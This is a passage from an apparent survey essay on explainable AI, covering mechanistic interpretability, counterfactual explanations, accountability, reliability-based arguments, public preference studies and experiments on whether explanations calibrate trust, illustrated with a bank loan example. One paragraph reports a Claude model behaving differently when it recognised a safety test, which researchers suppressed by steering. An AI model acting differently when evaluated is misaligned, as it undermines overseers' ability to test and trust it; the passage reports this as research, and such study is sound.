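The approach requires a description of the model as a set of logical constraints, as *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) points out, so an outsider who can only submit loan applications cannot use it. The explanations can also be too long. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) distinguishes between finding a set from which nothing can be dropped and finding the smallest set, which is much harder in theory. Marques-Silva replies that modern solvers often handle problems that look intractable in theory.

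### Looking inside the model

A guarantee about a model's inputs and outputs does not show how the model gets from one to the other. A second bank could copy the loan decisions without using the formula. Its program would look up the highest debt allowed for the applicant's income in a stored table and approve anyone whose debt is at or below it. The two banks would make identical decisions, but the explanation "it halves your income and subtracts your debt" would be true only of the first bank's program.

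Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's own, layer by layer.

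Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to extract explanations from the model itself. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internal parts and intervenes on them to establish what causes what. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a mechanistic explanation should predict the model's behaviour on new examples. Neither definition requires that anyone find the explanation satisfying.

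*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages: researchers break the model into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Suppose a neural network has learned to imitate the bank's decisions. A researcher finds an internal value that is 20 for the refused applicant and 30 for someone with an income of 60, and guesses that it represents half the person's income. To test this, she runs the network on the refused applicant again but replaces the 20 with 30. If she is right, the network should now act as if the score were 30 − 15 = 15 and approve the loan. If it still refuses, her description is wrong or incomplete.

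A successful swap is good evidence but not proof. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes interventions that change the output through a parallel pathway the network was not using, so that researchers credit the wrong part. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also suggests that the same behaviour may have more than one mechanistic explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to explain. Leo Gao, in his essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, wants to understand neural networks fully. He points out that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. His group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in new models that it trained to be easier to interpret. Gao also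 says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness that researchers can devise.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete understanding in favour of problems that they can test on current models. He draws on a result from a Claude model that behaved differently when it recognised a safety test. Researchers suppressed this recognition by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal values, without fully working out how it recognised tests. This is useful, but it controls the model more than it explains it. Barez and colleagues observe that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

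### The complete but useless description

The most faithful explanation of a neural network is the network itself. A list of its parameters, with the rules for combining them, is enough to predict every output and reproduce every internal step. But reading a billion parameters at one per second would take almost 32 years, and the reader still would not know why the network had rejected a particular loan application. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know everything about a network at this level and still do not understand it.

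This view needs a limit on what counts as an explanation, and a limit on length is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one program describes a model's internal state in text and another reconstructs the state from the description. The two programs could succeed by developing a private code, with strings like "bagh kel kel", that carries all the information but means nothing to a human reader. The explanation therefore has to use a vocabulary that people know.

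The person receiving the explanation still seems to matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand, and that their field can succeed only if people can understand what networks learn, which they admit is a conjecture. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) likewise concludes that faithfulness and plausibility are not enough, and that researchers must consider what people take an explanation to mean. For example, if the bank truthfully highlights the applicant's debt, she may think this means that nobody with a debt of 15 gets a loan.

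Defenders can reply that such limits are just parameters, which researchers can state in advance. Marques-Silva describes probabilistic explanations, which are shorter because they hold for most inputs instead of all of them. An income of 40 leads to refusal whenever the debt is above 10. With the widest ranges in the table, this happens two-thirds of the time if all debts from 0 to 30 are equally common. Once the bank has chosen how often an explanation must hold, the explanation can be calculated. Her income is enough if the bank requires 60 per cent of cases, but at 95 per cent the explanation must include her debt as well.

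Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, generalise this idea. They look for the least complex explanation that is faithful up to a threshold set by the user. They measure its complexity by how much information it takes to write down, and split this into two costs:

total cost = cost of describing the parts and their connections + cost of relating the parts to human concepts

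Researchers can use the model alone to calculate the complexity of describing its parts. Breaking the model into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces that complexity by at least as much as it increases the complexity of relating the parts to human concepts.

This is a good reply, but a limited one. The height of a doorway is a fact about the doorway, even though builders chose it to suit people's height. Similarly, a model either has or lacks an explanation of at most ten rules that is correct for 95 per cent of applicants, and one can check this without interviewing the applicants.

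But Gauderis and colleagues call the difficulty of relating a model's parts to human concepts subjective, because it depends on what the interpreter already knows. They also report that researchers have made less progress on it than on the other difficulty. A shorter description is not necessarily easier to understand, either. Vilone and Longo cite a user study in which people found some larger models more comprehensible. Researchers can check whether a model meets a given limit by examining the model alone, but whether the limit suits loan applicants depends on the applicants.

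Whoever sets the parameters can also influence the explanation. A bank that did not want to discuss how it treats people on low incomes could state an income range of 20 to 45, and then prove that the applicant's debt alone guaranteed her refusal.

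## The views that put accountability or tested reliability first

An explanation can accurately describe a bank's lending formula and be clear to a refused applicant without helping her get a loan or complain successfully. Some writers conclude that explanations matter for what they help people do, such as challenge a decision or get a better one next time. Others doubt that explanations are the right tool and would rather have someone test the system thoroughly and publish how often it is right.

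### Explanations to act on

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) want explanations to help a person affected by an automated decision understand it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. They argue that explanations can do this without describing the model's internal logic. Such a description would mean little to most people, and companies resist giving one because it could reveal trade secrets, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system.

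Counterfactual explanations avoid much of this difficulty because they describe only how the decision depended on facts about the person. Wachter and colleagues think people should get them for approvals as well as refusals, and even when a human took part in the decision. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond what they think European data protection law requires.

Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible, so someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. One of their measures divides each change by the typical spread of that variable (how far people's values usually lie from the median). For the loan:

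distance = change in income ÷ spread of incomes + change in debt ÷ spread of debts

The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, needs either 10 more income or 5 less debt. If the spread is 10 for incomes and 4 for debts, the income change has a distance of 10 ÷ 10 = 1 and the debt change 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25, so the bank would tell her about income. If the spread of debts is 8 instead, the debt change has a distance of 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, and the bank would tell her about debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest that offering several counterfactuals may often be better.

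Counterfactuals can help a rejected loan applicant contest the decision by showing which facts affected it. If the bank's file lists her debt as 15 when she owes 9, and a counterfactual shows that a debt of 10 would have been low enough, she knows that she was refused because of the mistake. Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues produced them for five law students whom a neural network had scored. For the two black students, the changes needed to reach an average score included being white. The students could not change their race, but this result would be very useful in a discrimination complaint.

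### The reasons behind the rules

A counterfactual shows what a bank's rule requires but not why the bank has it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that calls for explanation confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but the statistical patterns behind them defy intuition.

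Suppose the bank finds that people who apply after midnight miss more repayments, and takes 3 points off their scores. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 9 would score 20 − 9 = 11 in the afternoon but 8 at one in the morning. The rule is not inscrutable, because she can predict its effects and knows what to do differently. But neither she nor anyone else who looks only at the formula can tell whether the rule is reasonable.

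According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule that has been described to them. This works when the rule is obviously good or bad, but not when it is merely strange, and machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have imagined. They therefore want organisations to document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. For the midnight rule, the record might show whether the bank checked that the rule was not simply penalising night-shift workers.

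McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about safety in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. They argue that explanation methods can describe how a model produces an output but cannot justify it, and they trace the justification to decisions that people made during development. For instance, the developer of a self-driving car may accept more false alarms, such as mistaking a life-size picture in an advert for a pedestrian, to miss fewer real people. A feature attribution could show that the picture triggered the brakes, but not that the developer had made the right trade-off.

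One weakness of documentation is that the organisation under scrutiny writes it. A bank could document a bad decision carefully, so someone outside the bank has to read the record and be willing to disagree with it.

### How much explanation is enough

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, treat explainability as one input to accountability, alongside records that let auditors trace what a system did. They propose choosing the amount of explanation in three steps. The designer first establishes the context, including the audience, the law and how much harm the system could do. The designer then identifies which technical methods are available, and finally decides how much to explain about the whole system and about individual decisions.

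Their example is a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so she can brake. Engineers who investigate a crash need a detailed record of the car's decisions, which would overwhelm the driver.

Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds of cost and say that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits to society exceed their costs. This test seems sensible for deciding how detailed a record to keep. It fits less well with the idea that a bank owes the applicant an explanation, because an obligation to one person does not disappear when it is expensive to meet. The bank may also be the one estimating the harm, which it has an incentive to underestimate.

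A duty to explain also does not guarantee a useful explanation. Suppose the bank tells every refused applicant, "Your application did not reach the required score." This is true and easy to understand, but the applicant cannot check it against her own records or tell what to change. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons, which should rule out the least informative notices. But if the reason is "too much debt", she still does not know whether to pay off 1,000 euros or 10,000. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency. They distinguish it from interpretable AI, which they think can be useful even though it sometimes means accepting a less accurate model.

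The accountability view needs some standard of understanding to exclude useless notices, though it can be more modest than Páez's. The applicant has to be able to work out which facts in her file decided the case, and whether correcting or changing one of them would alter the result, but she does not have to grasp the whole formula. Finding out whether she can work this out requires asking her, so this view also depends on the recipient. Even an applicant who can prove that her file is wrong needs somebody at the bank with the power to reverse the decision.

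### Relying on tested performance

In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London questioned the demand for explainable AI in medicine, noting that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work can be a worse guide than a careful test of whether it does. When knowledge of causes is this unreliable, he thinks, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy.

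Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma developed a related argument, called computational reliabilism, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. A doctor could similarly be justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis given evidence that the algorithm is reliable, such as tests of the software, its record in use and expert judgement. But Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief that a patient has a tumour does not settle whether to operate, so doctors still have to deliberate about that.

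Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam were more critical of explanations themselves. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, they argued that expecting current explanation methods to help doctors make decisions about individual patients was a "false hope". A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's output. It might highlight one area of a lung without showing which of the many details in that area the model used. A doctor may assume that the model used the details she would have looked at. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended rigorous testing, including on data from elsewhere, and warned against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

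### *Beyond Explainable AI*

Ghassemi was also one of nearly fifty researchers behind a broader attack in February 2026. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, criticise after-the-fact explanations of complex models for users, not simple models that people can follow directly. They attribute five assumptions to the field and reject them all:

| Assumption | Main objection |
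|---|---|
| Explaining a model's inner workings is always necessary or helpful for trust | Acceptance depends more on other things, such as the difficulty of the task and whether people can modify the algorithm |
| AI systems reason much as people do | They detect statistical patterns instead of forming and testing hypotheses |
| People and AI systems both form knowledge largely by computing from data | People learn largely from each other, for example through teaching and reading |
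| AI can form reliable knowledge on its own | Human experts need to keep checking it |
| Explanations lead users to trust a system the right amount | Users may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence |

The first and last assumptions matter most, and experiments can test them. DARPA hoped that the explanations in its programme would produce appropriate trust. The field may not depend on the third and fourth, since a researcher can design a heat map without any theory of how people acquire knowledge.

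Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument about the many methods that explain a complex model with a simpler one. If the simple model matches the original completely, they argue, the original was interpretable all along and the simple model is unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, perhaps a fourth to explain the third, and so on without end.

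This argument seems to fail, because researchers can measure how well two models agree without building a third. They can give both models the same 1,000 loan applications and count how often they agree. If the models agree on 970, the simple one is a fairly good guide to the original's decisions, although it might reach them differently. Researchers would then be judging the simple model by its record, as Afroogh and colleagues recommend for AI systems.

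They would replace explainable AI with four lines of work. The most important is Interactive AI, in which experts in the relevant field help to develop a system, check its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it. They compare certified AI with paracetamol (acetaminophen), which people have used safely for decades although its mechanism is not fully understood. Patients take medicines because they trust their doctors and pharmacists, and users could rely on certified AI for similar reasons. The other three lines are research on when an AI system's outputs count as knowledge, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and continued study of models' internal workings, so explanation would still have a role, but mainly as a tool for specialists.

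Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. That may be true of a diagnosis. But even if a bank could predict every missed repayment, a loan applicant could still object to being judged by the hour at which she applied, because a prediction's accuracy does not show that the bank is entitled to use it.

### What a test result covers

Suppose the bank tests its software on 1,000 past borrowers and finds that it predicted correctly for 950 of them, or 95 per cent. Of these borrowers, 900 were employees and 100 were self-employed:

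| Borrowers | Number tested | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 882 | 98 per cent |
| Self-employed | 100 | 68 | 68 per cent |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95 per cent |

A self-employed applicant who relies on the overall figure will think much too highly of the software. Even 68 per cent may be wrong for her if her income is seasonal and hardly anyone else's in the test was. The test also covered only people who received loans, all 1,000 of them. The bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence about refusals, which are the decisions applicants most want to challenge.

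Good results can also depend on a coincidence in the test conditions. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that may mistake a dog for a wolf because the picture contains snow. It would do very well in a test where all the wolves, and none of the dogs, stood in snow. Afroogh and colleagues themselves describe software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to be detecting patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such software could fail in a hospital that organised its work differently.

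More varied tests might catch these problems, but only if someone thinks to include dogs in snow. A person who knows that the classifier uses snow can predict where it will fail, which they could not do from its accuracy alone. This gives people who favour reliability a good reason to want explanations. Somebody has to judge whether a new case is similar enough to the tested ones, and that is hard without knowing which similarities affect the model's output.

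The comparison with medicines also has limits. Paracetamol stays the same chemical, but developers update software and its users change. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* that a drug with an unknown mechanism can have dangerous side effects when combined with other drugs, and that AI systems may create similar risks when they interact.

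Experts can most easily certify a system when they can recognise a correct answer. If the system is more accurate than they are, a disagreement may mean that the experts are wrong. Only later outcomes can then show which answer was correct, and for a five-year loan that could take five years.

### What people choose

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who were not AI experts. People wanted explanations when these involved no trade-off. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave them average importance ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". In another study, with 170 Americans, the median rating was 5 for software that reviewed parole cases and 2 for software that organised pictures. People still valued explanations when the researchers varied a system's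 accuracy between 60 and 90 per cent.

The results changed when people had to choose between explainability and accuracy. Participants moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not accurate at all. On average, they preferred accuracy, both in the first such study, with 112 people, and in the second, with a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. High stakes made people want explanations more when explanations didn't reduce accuracy, but also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy.

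The preference was modest. In the larger study, the average answer was less than a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the stakes had a tiny effect. The question may also have favoured accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" could have made it seem more important. The other end of the slider also described a system that explains itself completely but is never right, which few people would want.

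van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much more time to think. They studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 members who roughly reflected the population of England. For five days in February 2019, the jurors heard from experts and discussed four uses of AI. They then voted for one of three systems: one less accurate than human experts but fully explained, one as accurate as experts and partly explained, and one more accurate than experts with no explanation.

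| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, middle accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 per cent | 14 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Recruitment | 19 per cent | 56 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Criminal justice | 42 per cent | 36 per cent | 22 per cent |

The jurors' reasons suggest that their preferences between accuracy and explanation depended at least partly on the setting. In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They also wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve. For kidney transplants, they thought that patients mainly needed to know that they had a match. But a patient with a match has received good news, like an applicant whose loan the bank has approved. A patient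 whom the software had repeatedly passed over might want to know why.

These figures come from 36 people, and the two juries did not always agree. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The witnesses for the medical uses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but those for recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, not people who would be subject to their decisions. This difference may have influenced how the jurors weighed accuracy against explanation.

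Professionals may have different priorities. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, although the survey did not include a trade-off with accuracy. Choosing between explainability and accuracy is not always necessary, since a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a more recent survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. This result is consistent with support for either a right to contest decisions or a system of certification, and it does not show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

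Some people who vote for accuracy still value explanations. In the kidney case, 92 per cent of jurors voted for the unexplained system, yet 36 per cent thought it at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation. A majority's preference also cannot settle what a bank owes to the person it refuses. People who choose between imaginary systems may behave differently when their own money is at stake.

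In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who could use an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This effect weakened when the explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that participants preferred not to know about the discrimination.

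Participants could also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. According to the research institute Harvard D3, they would pay 25.6 per cent less for one after receiving private information, even though the explanation would have helped them use that information. Lenders who behaved this way would buy too few explanations even for their own purposes, and would have still less reason to buy those that applicants need to challenge lenders.

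## Does explaining an AI system make trust better placed?

Other lenders will read explanations whenever they can get them. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them tell the software's good predictions from its bad ones. A loan officer who follows the software more often will benefit from more of its correct predictions but also act on more of its mistakes. Researchers have often measured how much people trust a system without checking whether they trust it in the right cases.

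### Trust and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust comes from research on organisations by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. In 1995 they defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. A loan officer who signs a refusal the software recommended without opening the file is vulnerable in this sense, because she will have to answer for any mistake. If she reworks every calculation herself, she is hardly trusting the software. An explanation may therefore give her a reason to trust the software, or it may let her check the output so that she has less need to trust it.

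John Lee and Katrina See applied the idea to automation in a 2004 paper. They wanted people's trust to match what a machine can do, since too much trust leads people to misuse the machine and too little leads them to neglect it. They also distinguished calibration, how well trust matches capability overall, from resolution, how finely trust follows differences in capability. An officer who expected the bank's software to be right 95 per cent of the time for every applicant would be well calibrated on average, but her resolution would be poor, because the software was right about only 68 per cent of self-employed applicants.

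In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and three colleagues added the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an officer trusts good software because its screen is attractive, that trust is unwarranted, and it becomes harmful if someone replaces the software with a worse program that has the same screen. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe the usual test, in which researchers vary a system's trustworthiness and see whether people's reliance changes with it.

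Jacovi and his colleagues thought that trust could be warranted in two ways. A person may see that the system reasons in a way she approves of, or she may have evidence that its results are good. Explanations mainly help with the first, and only if they are faithful, because with an unfaithful explanation she would be approving of reasoning the system did not use.

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* that engineers should aim for trustworthiness instead of trust. They quote twelve papers that assume explanations will increase trust, then cite experiments in which explanations had no effect or reduced it. They give three likely reasons: some people already trust the system as much as they can, some cannot follow the explanation, and sometimes the explanation succeeds by revealing a problem with the system.

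Under one definition, a system is trustworthy to a person if it works properly in the context and she would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Designers have more control over trustworthiness than over trust, which also depends on advertising and on what a person's friends think. It is also usually worse for everyone to trust an untrustworthy system than for no one to trust a trustworthy one. A racist risk assessment, for example, does more damage if the judge believes it.

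Kästner and colleagues think that accurate explanations contribute to the second part of the definition by giving people good grounds for their beliefs, though they say this is a theoretical point. Their argument does not show that explanations are necessary, since a published record of test results could also supply good grounds. Experiments are needed to show whether people who receive explanations form the beliefs that they would be justified in holding.

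### Why more trust is not better trust

Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, a person follows it in 75 of the right cases and 15 of the wrong ones. She overrules it in the other 5 wrong cases and gets these right, because there are only two possible answers. She therefore makes 75 + 5 = 80 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows it in 78 of the right cases and 18 of the wrong ones, and overrules it in the other 2 wrong cases, so she again makes 78 + 2 = 80 correct decisions.

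| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanations | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 78 | 10 | 88 | 88 |
| Always following the AI | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanations raise her agreement with the AI from 90 to 96, but she still makes 80 correct decisions. They also make her worse at telling right advice from wrong. Without explanations, she follows right advice 94 per cent of the time and wrong advice 75 per cent of the time. With them, she follows right advice 98 per cent of the time and wrong advice 90 per cent of the time. The third row shows what better-placed trust would look like. She agrees with the AI slightly less than she does without explanations, and makes eight more correct decisions.

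Counting correct decisions can also mislead. If an explanation made her 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, she would follow 4 more right recommendations and 1 more wrong one. Because the AI is usually right, she would make 3 more correct decisions without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overruled incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore came from participants following correct advice more often, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people to tell good advice from bad.

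### The pooled evidence

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is a weak correlation, as differences in explainability would account for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the differences in trust.

The results also varied widely around the average. About 78 per cent of the variation between studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Given the estimated size of those differences, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38, so explanations may do almost nothing for trust in some settings and matter a fair amount in others.

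Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and people's answers may not match what they would do. The other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced correlations that could be pooled. A correlation also doesn't show whether explanations made people trust a system or people who already trusted it were more inclined to call it explainable. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether explanations make trust better placed, because the persuasive explanations in the 100-case example would also produce a positive correlation.

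In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in how often they followed advice unexplained. Participants who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less, though both associations were small. The evidence may have given participants something to compare the advice with, or sceptical people may have been more likely to look at it.

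Two other meta-analyses examined decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. These losses were typical of decision-making tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, who found that explanations often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone.

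Both results fit the example. A person working with an AI can do better than either would alone only if she overrules the AI mostly when it is wrong. If she can't tell when it is wrong, and it is more accurate than she is, she will do better by following it every time.

The evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Of 57 studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported that clinicians trusted a system more or were more willing to use it. Only 11 reported an observable improvement in how clinicians used it, though some of the others may not have looked for one. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as warranted trust requires. But explanations sometimes made clinicians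 accept wrong advice, and clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one. Learning that a system is bad may be easier than noticing when a good one makes a mistake.

### Explanations for right and wrong advice

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

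In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the likely cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, though the difference between those two results could be chance. The explanations were heat maps of chest X-rays, and for the biased models they could highlight areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. An explanation can expose an error only to someone who recognises it, and seeing these heat maps didn't protect the clinicians much.

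Language models have since made it easy to explain predictions in fluent prose. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. They followed the AI more with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase seemed to come largely from following wrong predictions.

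Marusich and colleagues expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness, but it fell back in the extreme group, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. The result for the neutral style is more worrying, because it means people can become less discerning after reading an ordinary explanation, even when the designer isn't trying to manipulate them.

Expertise may partly protect people from misleading explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which language-model explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. If the laypeople's figures are percentage points from the same starting level, explanations would improve their accuracy overall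 as long as the AI was right more than about 62 per cent of the time, because 0.62 × 13 and 0.38 × 21 are both about 8. Above that rate, a developer could truthfully say that explanations helped patients on average, even though patients who got wrong advice would be worse off for having read them.

### When the same kind of explanation helps and fails

The effect of explanations also seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, ran three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a grid. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. When they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, but their confidence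 rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. One experiment used the visual puzzles and the other used LSAT questions. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly in both. "Error recovery" here means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and choosing the correct one.

| Task and support | Correct AI answers followed | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
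|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 57.0 per cent |
| Visual puzzles, AI's probabilities | 75.8 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 60.5 per cent |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5 per cent | 27.5 per cent | 48.5 per cent |
| LSAT, written explanation | 89.2 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 72.5 per cent |
| LSAT, AI's probabilities | 55.0 per cent | 35.0 per cent | 47.0 per cent |

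On the LSAT questions, students with a language model's explanation followed good advice more often and recovered from more errors. They did better than the AI, which scored 60 per cent. Explanations written by LSAT experts helped much less, and students who were given them scored 55.5 per cent. Although the paper's title suggests the opposite, these results are some of the best evidence that an explanation can make reliance more appropriate.

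Cohen and colleagues softened their claims as they revised the paper. In an early version, they wrote that explanations of the visual puzzles "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, and that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance without reliably improving accuracy. In the revised discussion, they wrote that the differences in recovery on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant, and that no kind of support was consistently best.

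The more cautious claims are easier to defend. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so the 16.2 per cent recovery rate is 13 decisions out of 80. In both tasks, the paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which suggests a mistake. The two tasks used different AI models and explanations of different quality, so the experiments cannot show that the difference between pictures and words was responsible for the different results.

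### Learning when not to trust

People might correct for persuasive explanations if they could find out how often a system is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability and logic. Students discussed four questions with an AI adviser that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. They then discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always disagreed with them. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded them on the last question.

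| Last question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser previously right | Adviser previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90 per cent | 89 per cent |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67 per cent | 21 per cent |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38 per cent | 48 per cent |

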